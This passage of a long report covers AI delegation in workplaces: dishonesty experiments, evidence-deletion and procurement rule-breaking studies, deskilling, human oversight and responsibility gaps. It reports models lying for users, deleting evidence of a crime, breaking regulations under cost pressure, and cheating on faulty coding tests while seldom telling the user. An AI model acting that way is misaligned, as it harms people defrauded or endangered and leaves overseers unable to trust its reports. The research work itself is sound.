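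In the tax game, that prohibition again worked best, reducing the odds of full compliance with dishonest requests by 94 percent. Other warnings at the end of the message also led to mostly honest reports, except from Llama. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no significant effect.

A manager who wants to cheat will not add a prohibition to the request, so the company running the software would have to foresee each kind of cheating and add the prohibitions automatically. A packaging plant could append "never record a rest period that did not take place" to every scheduling request, but this would not stop the model from understating overtime.

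### Evidence from newer models

No other team appears to have published a direct replication. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, computationally reproduced the main results of a related experiment by Leib and colleagues. In that experiment, advice to be dishonest increased dishonest behaviour by about 15 percent, and telling people whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference.

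Researchers have also tested whether newer models carry out improper instructions. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 models that they were monitoring messages at a fictional bank and should obey its chief executive and protect its profits. The messages implied that the chief executive had injured an employee who had discovered fraud. The chief executive then told the model to delete that employee's messages. Over ten runs each, twelve models deleted evidence at least five times, and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run, while Gemini 3 Pro deleted evidence in nine.

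Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the four models that never complied, although it had almost always agreed to lie about die rolls. One scenario cannot show how models behave in general, but the contrast suggests that a model can refuse to hide a violent crime and still help with petty fraud. Much workplace misconduct, such as rounding up a rest break, is closer to petty fraud.

A principal may get misconduct without asking for it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models buy toner cartridges for a company. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent when the prompt added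 that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equaled the extra cost of using a certified supplier, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average.

Across different wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent, depending on the model. When a company's board had ordered managers to put cost first, five models complied at most 4 percent of the time. Mentioning an urgent deadline lowered compliance even more. With a small fine and no instruction to put the law first, no model complied more than 9 percent of the time.

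The deadline test described the regulation as a fact instead of a command, which left more doubt about whether it was binding. The certified suppliers also took at least a week to deliver, so the deadline was a real reason to avoid them. Even so, an employee who writes "we need this by Thursday" is protected from blame in much the same way as someone who turns a dial towards profit, because neither has told anyone to break a rule.

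When someone asked the model to double-check its answer, it often corrected a choice that broke the rule and usually kept one that followed it. The regulation appeared in the model's stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,700 violations, so a reviewer who read that reasoning would usually have had a warning.

Models are not always open about cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks with a faulty test that could be passed only by cheating. Three models cheated in a total of 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27 percent of them. Pressure raised the odds of cheating. Across five models, stated willingness to take shortcuts was only weakly related to how often they cheated, although a comparison of so few models is imprecise. A company should therefore test a model on the company's own tasks instead of asking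 the model whether it would cheat.

Neither Rivasseau nor Okamoto and colleagues tested the strongest models available in late 2026. Their results show that the problem persisted in models released after GPT-4 and that models differ widely, so a company makes an ethical decision when it chooses which model to buy.

### Whether a machine absorbs the blame

People may also delegate to avoid punishment. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave participants ten logic puzzles, whose results determined how much another person earned. Participants could let their own answers count or rely on an agent, which was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other. The researchers programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the participants. Participants could then reward others for their decisions by giving them money, or punish them by taking money away.

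When things went badly, people who had delegated to a machine fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a person, but the choice made no difference when things went well. Participants did not seem to expect this, since they were no more likely to delegate to the machine. They took part in only a single session, however, and managers who see colleagues escape blame this way year after year may learn to expect it.

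*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people delegated at least 20 percent of decisions in every situation across several economic games, and more than half of their decisions about whether to trust someone. They may have delegated to avoid blame, or to avoid writing a justification, which they had to do only when they decided for themselves. Blame seems less likely to be the main reason, because they delegated slightly more often when the other player could not see that they had delegated and so could not blame the AI instead.

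How much delegation protects people from blame also depends on the machine. *The Double Standard of Ownership* notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. In its own experiments, participants never blamed a piece of property more than its owner. Using a scheduler that the company owns may therefore protect a plant supervisor from blame more than it protects the company.

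### Machines as moral judges and as checkers

In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people were averse to machines making moral decisions, for example in medicine and law. Later findings have been less uniform, and Hüholt and Szech's participants even chose an AI more often than a person. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined how appropriate people found the choices that models made on someone's behalf in games about dividing money. People found it as acceptable for a model to reject an offer as for a person. But they judged a model more harshly than a person for giving little to someone who could not refuse, and in one game they rated even its generous offers as less acceptable than a person's.

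Whether people accept AI in ethical matters may depend on its role. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguished deciding what is right from checking that a company follows rules it has already accepted. In four of their five studies, participants read about a company that used either an AI or a human executive to check that it met its ethical standards. For athletic shoes, average willingness to buy was 4.88 out of 7 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive. The AI's advantage was similar for milk and T-shirts and larger for a bank.

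Participants thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives, such as a bonus that depends on profits. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers told some participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put money ahead of ethics. If motives were the explanation, the advantage should have disappeared. Willingness to buy fell sharply for both, but the AI's lead stayed almost exactly the same. Participants still suspected the human of ulterior motives more than the AI, so the test neither confirmed nor ruled out this explanation.

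The fifth study asked 302 people whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 for checking compliance with standards and 34 for setting the standards. People were more open to the AI as a checker, but on average they did not prefer it in either role.

An AI buyer has no bonus to earn, but it can still act on the motives of the people who instruct it, so its lack of self-interest is a questionable reason to trust it. Several of the models that Okamoto and colleagues tested almost stopped following the regulation once the board put cost first. A garment company that wants an impartial check on forced labour would do better to let someone outside the purchasing department control the checker's instructions.

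### How people treat one another

Delegation can affect people who neither gave the instruction nor carried it out. *Deployment of algorithms in management tasks reduces prosocial motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2024) found that workers were less inclined to help colleagues when algorithms performed management tasks. The paper attributes this to workers seeing other people more as objects. At the packaging plant, an operator might swap shifts as a favour when a supervisor asks, but see less reason to when the software treats all certificate holders as interchangeable.

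Other research is consistent with this concern but does not test it directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites a survey of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. It also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine than with a person.

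In one study, however, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative. They played a collective-risk game, in which all members of a group stand to lose money unless together they contribute enough to a shared fund. One possible reason is that a person who sets a policy in advance cannot withdraw in anger after someone else contributes too little. If so, a plant might get fairer results by asking operators to agree on rules for sharing night shifts before anyone knows whose turn is next.

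### From cents to companies

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the die rolls, and the money came from a research budget. A manager who falsifies safety records may gain a promotion, but may also go to prison or injure someone they know. Firms also have auditors, colleagues who might talk about the misconduct, and managers who give instructions every day for years. Because of these differences, the 85 percent cheating rate is not a reliable estimate of how many managers would cheat when their software lets them prioritize profit.

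Small games are better at isolating causes. The first study assigned participants to interfaces at random, so the large differences in honesty came from the interfaces and not from what kind of person prefers each one. Behaviour in the die-roll task also predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory. The games are good evidence that vague goals make misconduct easier, but they are not a good basis for predicting how much misconduct a particular firm will have.

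Some real cases look similar. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-hailing software, set to maximise profit, that urged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. Such cases show that a profit goal can produce conduct nobody specified, but not whether the managers would have behaved better with a more explicit interface.

A large firm could test this by randomly giving half of its supervisors a scheduler with a cost slider and the other half one that makes them state each exception to the rest rules. It could then compare the shift logs with the times operators actually clocked in and out.

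## How delegation changes work and skill in factories and warehouses

Once scheduling software makes the packaging plant's call-outs, the supervisor who used to make them talks to operators less and gets less practice at judging who can cope with another night, but may still have to take over when the software fails. Nobody seems to have measured such changes across many factories. Most of the evidence comes from small studies of one or two sites and from Amazon's warehouses, where figures are plentiful but disputed.

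### Two ways of knowing a plant

In *Process industry disrupted* (2025), Vegter, Blok and Wesselink followed AI projects at a chemical plant and a pharmaceutical plant. The chemical plant's data-analysis tool was still in development, while the pharmaceutical plant had just introduced one. They interviewed staff and, because of the pandemic, toured the plants through tablets that operators carried. Four of the six companies they had talked to declined to take part, partly because managers saw little direct benefit.

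Operators knew the chemical plant from looking after it. They walked past silos, heaters and coolers to check temperatures and pressures and look for leaks, and took samples to the laboratory. Engineers saw the plant as a technical system to improve. One said only four or five of 30 operators really understood the process, while the rest reasoned from experience. The engineer still valued their tinkering, because a fix that worked gave engineers an idea of what to automate. Another comment was that "in principle the operator shouldn't do anything" while the plant ran normally.

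Managers at the chemical plant expected each operator on a shift to carry more responsibility because, although nobody was losing a job, the plant needed fewer new staff. Operators who used to fix leaking pipes would also have to deal with crashed programs.

The tool could also give engineers more power. Its developer wanted operators at the meeting where staff discussed it, but nobody invited them, on the grounds that they had little access to video calls. Those present agreed to leave the tool with a technologist for the time being. The plant manager argued, reasonably, that operators have to be cautious and an unfinished tool would distract them with alerts. But if operators join only when a tool is finished, they have little influence over what it measures.

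At the pharmaceutical plant, the tool gave operators a second screen to watch. It once alerted a senior operator by email that the pH in a tank was falling, before the regular monitor showed a problem, and the operator fixed it quickly. But nobody could watch the second screen for eight hours, and the operator's colleagues stopped logging in. A data specialist at the plant complained that models often flagged a process without showing why.

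Vegter and colleagues warn that AI might deepen the imbalance between engineers and operators, but acknowledge that their study is too small to generalise from. Operators at the chemical plant were not yet using the tool, so the findings from there cover only what people expected. Operators at the pharmaceutical plant kept control by ignoring the tool, so they missed its early warnings.

### Planning with and without reasons

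*Ethik trifft Effizienz* (Pleshkanovska, 2025), a case study from Hannover's university of applied sciences, examines a manufacturer with about 580 employees that had introduced a self-learning planning tool and a camera system for finding defects. Pleshkanovska interviewed ten managers and employees and read internal documents. Manual planning took 28 percent less time on average, defect detection improved by 17 percent, and maintenance forecasts prevented two unplanned stoppages.

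Managers liked being able to delegate routine decisions. A production worker complained that the machine would suddenly reorder jobs for no clear reason. There may have been a good reason, such as avoiding a tool change, but the worker could not ask for it or point out a mistake in it. Three interviewees said being able to ask about the AI's logic had increased their trust.

The firm also set up an AI governance board and wrote down who was responsible for which wrong decisions. When the system raised a false maintenance alarm, staff had a set procedure for working out who was accountable.

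The evidence is limited because Pleshkanovska studied a single firm, had no similar firm without AI for comparison, and validated the findings with help from the company's own project team. The 17 percent could also be either a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If the firm had been catching 70 percent of defects, the new figure could be 82 or 87 percent. The paper doesn't report what happened to the time planners saved, which could have led to less pressure or fewer planners. The case is good evidence only that a system can save time and still seem arbitrary to the people who work under it.

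*Human-centered approaches in working environments needs ethical reflection* (Krings and Frey, 2024) describes a project in the Karlsruhe region of Germany where planners had to discuss their reasons. Krings and Frey argue that workers can no longer adapt to new systems by learning on the job alone, because AI changes how people and machines interact and makes workplaces more complex. In one manufacturing company, foremen had assigned tasks by unwritten norms, which sometimes caused dissatisfaction. The project team had to agree on what a fair plan was before developers could build an assistant for this job.

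The team first gave everyone the same walking distance and weight to lift. The works council (the employees' elected representatives) and the representative for disabled workers helped change this, because an equal load is harder on someone who is older or has a disability. The developers then chose written rules instead of a machine-learning model, which would have copied the foremen's past decisions. The foremen still make the final plan.

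In this case, automation made the foremen's reasons easier to discuss. But Krings and Frey note that the process included the foremen but not the workers whose tasks they plan. Public funding also relieved the company of the usual pressure to raise productivity. The paper does not report whether the plans became fairer.

### Pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to a worker's station one after another, and software counts how many items the worker handles each hour. Automated systems also start disciplinary procedures against slow workers. Together, these systems make decisions that workers and supervisors could otherwise make, such as when to slow down and whether someone has a good reason for being slow.

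The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) was written by staff for the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon warehouse workers told them of targets as high as picking 450 items an hour or sealing 600 small packages an hour, which is one package every six seconds. The 135 workers they interviewed were not a random sample. The report's injury rates are more reliable because they come from records that employers must send to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration. In each year from 2017 to 2023, Amazon's injury rate was nearly double the average for other warehouses.

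The report also describes research by an internal Amazon team called Project Soteria. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, Amazon paused automatic write-ups for slow work and gave workers unlimited unpaid time off. Injuries fell sharply. The team studied about 423,000 employees and linked both policies to the drop in injuries. It asked Amazon to keep the pause in place during further research and to test more flexible time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for proposals that would not reduce productivity.

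Soteria then looked for the highest work rates that would keep the risk of injury below a threshold. As with any hard limit, reducing the risk further did not count as an improvement.

In a later pilot, workers who picked items spent at least a quarter of each shift on another job. Musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and sprains, fell by half. The picking rate dropped from 300 to 260 items an hour, then rose above its starting level. Amazon has said it uses some job rotation, but the committee's staff found no evidence that it made this programme permanent.

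Soteria also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived. Amazon asked another team, Core AI, to check the analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury because of their "frailty".

Neither team's analysis settles whether the pace causes injuries. Soteria's early evidence came from a period when the pandemic was changing many things at once. Core AI acknowledged that some workers may have been slow because they were already hurt, and it had no data on the targets workers were trying to meet. Amazon could have learned more by adding the gap at randomly chosen stations and comparing injuries, but it dropped the proposed pilot on Core AI's advice.

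Amazon called the Senate report selective and outdated, and said it had never used Soteria's flawed analysis. It said it bases its expectations on what workers at each site achieve. Setting targets this way could still push the pace up, because if workers speed up to avoid a write-up, the next target may be higher.

The company also argued that deliveries had become faster while its US rate of recordable injuries (those that need more than first aid) fell by 28 percent from 2019 to 2023. However, it attributed the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast people work, and the two trends do not show whether a faster pace injures more workers.

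The two sides also disagree about which warehouses to compare. Amazon prefers to compare itself with the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees. The Nation (2024) reported an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, which found that Amazon itself employs 79 percent of the workers in that category. Without Amazon, the average was 3.8 injuries per 100 employees, compared with Amazon's 6.5. Amazon replied that competitors report injuries under different codes.

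Amazon has done better in legal disputes. It says a judge in Washington state threw out citations against it after six weeks of testimony, ruling that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous, and that the decision survived an appeal. It also says OSHA withdrew ergonomic citations in a settlement without requiring new safety controls. These outcomes are evidence that no one has proved the pace dangerous, but they do not establish that the work is safe.

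Both sides can cite later data. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), an analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, counted 39,062 recordable injuries and illnesses at Amazon's US facilities in 2024. It also calculated that the injury rate was 80 percent above the company's target for 2025. Amazon had pledged to halve its rate, so the rate had fallen by only about 10 percent from the pledge's starting point. Amazon reports that its global rate improved by 43 percent over the six years to 2025, including 14 percent in the last year. The different starting points and the global scope of Amazon's figures may explain part of the gap.

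A falling injury rate can still be much higher than other companies' rates. There is strong evidence that people get hurt more often in Amazon's warehouses than in others. The pace of work is plausibly a major cause, but the published evidence does not show how much of the difference it explains.

### Safer and less monotonous work

Delegation can also make work easier on the body. Amazon says its software now directs workers to store and pick products between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. A supervisor could tell workers to avoid the highest and lowest shelves, but could hardly choose a suitable shelf for every item.

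Machines can take over tedious tasks too. The senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant no longer had to count cells by hand and found the work less heavy, but the amount of work did not fall, because someone still had to install the probes and check their measurements. Camera inspection, like the Hannover firm's, can spare people hours of looking at identical parts.

The data used to identify slow workers could also give early warning of strain. Another Amazon team, Project Elderwand, estimated that to protect their backs, people picking items in robotic warehouses should make no more than 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift. The average was 2,398. The team proposed that software should stop assigning tasks to anyone working too fast and tell them to take a break.

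Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1 percent. But 1,940 is 19.1 percent below 2,398, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The team also estimated that each extra 100 items raises injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which implies a reduction of only about 3 or 4 percent.

Amazon says a pilot showed that the breaks were ineffective. The Senate HELP Committee says the planned pilot was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. The pilot therefore seems to have tested the software rather than whether fewer picks would protect workers' backs.

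### How unused skills decline

People stay good at judging things by making judgements and finding out when they are wrong. When a system judges first, they may look less carefully and practise less. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Vegter and colleagues cite Matt Beane's argument that AI limits trainees' chances to learn on the job, because experts do less of the hands-on work that trainees used to watch and then try.

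Such a loss is hard to notice while the system works. It would matter most at a site like the chemical plant, where the manager expected operators to rely more on their own skill as fewer of them worked each shift.

Factories have published few measurements of skill before and after automation, but doctors have tested how AI affects skill in colonoscopy, a camera examination for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) noted that regular exposure to AI might train doctors or weaken their skills, and examined how well doctors did without it.

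*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises the results of a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

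The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the season or the kind of patient could explain some of the fall. It also could not show whether any loss would last. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2026) with 13 doctors in Norway, who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

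| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, while using it for other patients | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | not measured | 36.3% |

The Norwegian figures count procedures that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so their levels are not directly comparable with the Polish ones. Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. While AI was available, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose to 39.5 percent, but the experienced doctors did not improve.

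The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors' unaided performance could suffer while they regularly use AI and recover once they stop. In Poland, after adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding a growth fell by 31 percent. The Norwegian confidence intervals make a lasting loss that large unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, so their results are especially uncertain.

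Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, and doctors who were already good at finding growths learned faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls this a reassuring signal. But the study lasted three years, and doctors might have improved in that time without AI.

Visual inspection is the factory task most like looking for growths in the bowel. The Hannover firm could test for a similar loss of skill by occasionally asking inspectors to find known defects without the camera system. The medical results are a weaker guide to production planning, which depends more on knowing how a plant and its people behave than on spotting things.

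### Whether moral skills decline too

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that people can lose moral skills through lack of practice, which Vallor calls moral deskilling. A supervisor may learn from years of telephone calls that an operator who agrees too quickly is afraid to refuse. If software messages operators instead, the supervisor makes fewer calls, and a new supervisor may never learn to recognise the fear.

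The colonoscopy studies do not test this idea, and moral skill is harder to measure than skill at colonoscopy because no laboratory can confirm the right answer. A plant could start with cases where people who know the work agree on the answer. For example, it could ask supervisors to handle a call-out without software, in which an operator briefly mentions recent surgery. It could then record whether the supervisors notice the remark, ask about it and change the plan.

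The plant would need to test supervisors before the scheduler arrived, while they were using it and after a period without it. It would also need a comparison group, such as supervisors at sites randomly chosen to get the scheduler later. If supervisors noticed the important fact in 80 percent of cases without the scheduler and 70 percent with it, a study would need about 300 cases in each group to detect the difference reliably. Twenty supervisors in each group could handle 15 cases each, but more supervisors would be better because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

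A persistent drop in only the scheduler group would be good evidence of moral deskilling. Fewer conversations with operators would not be enough, because a supervisor might talk less and still notice what matters. The test could also show an improvement. For instance, the foremen in the Karlsruhe project may have become better at recognising unfair workloads after discussing what fairness required.

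Worse treatment of operators would not prove that supervisors had lost skill. A supervisor may notice that an operator is recovering from surgery but have no way to change the roster. Training would not help in that case, because the supervisor has lost the power to act.

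## Human oversight and responsibility after the handover

The usual remedy for bad automated decisions is a person who can check, correct or stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three ways to do this. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches the system and intervenes when something looks wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall results.

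Suppose the packaging plant asks a supervisor to approve every call-out. The supervisor needs time, and 120 recommendations in an eight-hour shift leave four minutes for each if the supervisor does no other work. They need information, such as whether an operator has just had surgery, and enough skill to see why it matters. They need the authority to change the roster. They also need a reason to disagree, which a supervisor whose bonus depends on labour costs may not have.

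Employers control most of these conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it does not harm their careers. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that managers must decide when and for how long staff may look for an explanation of an AI's output. Without such a rule, a supervisor who spends ten minutes questioning one call-out may seem slow.

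### Automation bias and bad overrides

Automation bias is undue deference to a machine's output. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission when they follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Experts show this bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

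Overseers can also reject good advice. For example, a supervisor might correct 60 percent of an AI scheduler's bad recommendations but replace 4 percent of its good ones with bad decisions.

| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Accurate scheduler | Poor scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 50 | 300 |
| Bad ones the supervisor corrects | 30 | 180 |
| Good ones the supervisor spoils | 38 | 28 |
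| Bad decisions after the review | 58 | 148 |

The same supervisor halves the errors of the poor scheduler but adds to those of the accurate one. If a system is wrong at rate e, and the overseer corrects a share c of its wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides a share f of its correct ones, review reduces errors only when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. Overseers must therefore intervene more selectively as systems improve. A review that adds small errors may still be worthwhile if it prevents a few disastrous ones.

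It can be hard to tell whether an overseer is deferring too much to the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people often do not know what the unbiased answer would have been, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. A plant could get better evidence by occasionally inserting a recommendation it knows is bad, such as calling in someone on sick leave, and counting how many supervisors stop it.

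### What oversight policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined that word precisely, but together they suggested that overseers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on the algorithm.

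Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without reading it. Human discretion often makes outcomes worse. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches correct as actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

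Green also objects that oversight policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before they start.

Some overseers do well. Green mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, a minority of the judges improved on the algorithm they oversaw. These exceptions support Green's demand for evidence, because a policy that only requires a human overseer offers no way to tell these overseers from the rest. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), also considers many common assumptions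 about human oversight too optimistic.

### Overseers of a discriminatory system

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university tested whether overseers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they returned. The researchers then used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models did not receive this information.

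The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some chose alone, while others got advice from either a fair model or a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Participants who chose alone favoured women. Those advised by a fair model favoured neither sex. Those advised by a generic model favoured men, although the researchers had warned them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The generic models also biased participants' choices against Italians, and the fair models did not reduce bias by nationality.

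Participants did not follow the advice closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and they followed fair and generic models equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But a system's bias can still influence an overseer who rejects much of its advice, because a slight push in the same direction over many decisions changes who gets hired.

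These overseers had the authority to disagree with the AI, but most of them would have earned more money by following either kind of model completely. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that organisations should stop relying on individual overseers and build a system that addresses both human and AI bias. The results support the criticism of relying on individual overseers more than they support the proposed system, which the experiment did not test. Smaller measures may help a little. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that in a University of Washington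 hiring experiment, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases.

### Meaningful human control

If approving a decision does not guarantee control over it, control must depend on other conditions. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and knew they would have to answer for what it did.

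A press that stops when a hand breaks a light beam can meet both conditions, although nobody intervenes at the moment of danger. It meets the tracking condition because it responds to the risk of injury, which is the reason people care about, and the tracing condition because an engineer understood and approved the design. A scheduler may meet neither if its supervisor approves every message without reading it. The plant could check tracking by changing one fact, such as whether an operator has just had surgery, and seeing whether the roster changes. It could check tracing by asking the person who signed off on the scheduler what it does in such a case.

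The tracking condition is difficult to apply because it depends on which human reasons are "relevant". A scheduler that always picks the cheapest operators perfectly tracks a manager's wish to save money but leaves out the operators' reasons for needing rest. Someone has to decide whose reasons count before anyone can measure how well the system tracks them.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the packaging plant also seals sterile dressings for hospitals, and a learning system adjusts the sealing machine's temperature to save energy and avoid scorching the packs. When a new kind of film arrives, the system lowers the temperature by six degrees. About 4,000 packs leave the plant with weak seals, and two patients get infections.

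In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for harms like this. The argument has five steps:

1. We can fairly blame people for a harm only if they had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A system that learns changes its own behaviour in response to data, so its makers and operators can neither fully predict nor fully control what it does.
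3. The people behind the system therefore do not meet the conditions for blame.
4. The machine cannot bear the blame either.
5. The harm still seems to call for someone to answer for it.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon deliberately killed soldiers who had surrendered, its programmers could say that it was built to make its own choices, and the commanding officer that nobody ordered the killing. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

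Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this debate combines several problems. The dressing plant could have all four gaps they describe.

| Gap | What is missing | At the dressing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affects | The operator cannot tell the hospital why the temperature fell |
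| Public accountability | An explanation that citizens can demand from institutions | A health inspector cannot learn how the machine came to be approved |
| Active responsibility | People who see preventing the harm as their job | The engineers and the purchasing team each assume the other checks new film |

Closing one gap can leave another open. If the manager resigned, the hospital would have someone to blame, but it still would not know why the seals failed or whether the next delivery was safe. The active responsibility gap may matter most in practice, because it is the only one people can close before anyone gets hurt.

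### Whether there is a gap at all

Several philosophers think existing practices can handle these cases. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders have control over what autonomous weapons do and can be responsible because they are in command, even if they do not choose each target. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. People can demand reasons, insist on changes or impose penalties without first finding one person who controlled everything. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to specify when it occurs and why it would be bad.

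Three versions of the sealing failure help test these views. In one, the supplier had told the plant to test every new film, and the manager skipped the test to save a day. The manager could not have predicted a drop of six degrees, but could have foreseen that untested film might seal weakly. Himmelreich's reply fits this case well, because choosing where and how to use a system is a form of control. If Matthias's argument requires people to predict the exact error, it requires too much foresight.

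In another version, the plant tested the film properly, but an unknown chemical reaction weakened the seals. Nobody deserves blame, just as nobody would for a hidden flaw in a steel bolt. The plant should still recall the packs, compensate the patients and explain what happened. Tigard's flexible practices can accommodate all of this, and since the failure was an accident, it would be odd to call the absence of a culprit a responsibility gap.

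Blame is harder to assign in the last version, where the controller lowered the heat because it had learned that the plant's sensor could not detect this kind of weak seal. A technician who knowingly exploited such a blind spot to save energy would be reckless. But the controller is not a suitable target for blame, and its designers had taken every precaution that was standard at the time. The patients could reasonably feel wronged, not just unlucky, yet there would be nobody to blame.

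A responsibility gap occurs when a machine does something that would be blameworthy in a person, even though the people behind it were careful. This answers Königs's challenge to specify when such gaps occur. These cases are probably rarer than Matthias feared, and each kind becomes rarer as people learn about it. Engineers now know that learning systems exploit flaws in how their performance is measured, so a designer who ignored that risk today would be careless. However, new abilities can still lead to failures that nobody expects.

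Having no one to blame for an error also does less harm than having no one to explain or fix it, since that can leave other patients in danger. *Artificial intelligence in industry* (Marszałek-Kotzur, 2025), a review of 110 publications, finds that industry has given too little thought to who is responsible when machines make decisions.

### The nearest worker takes the blame

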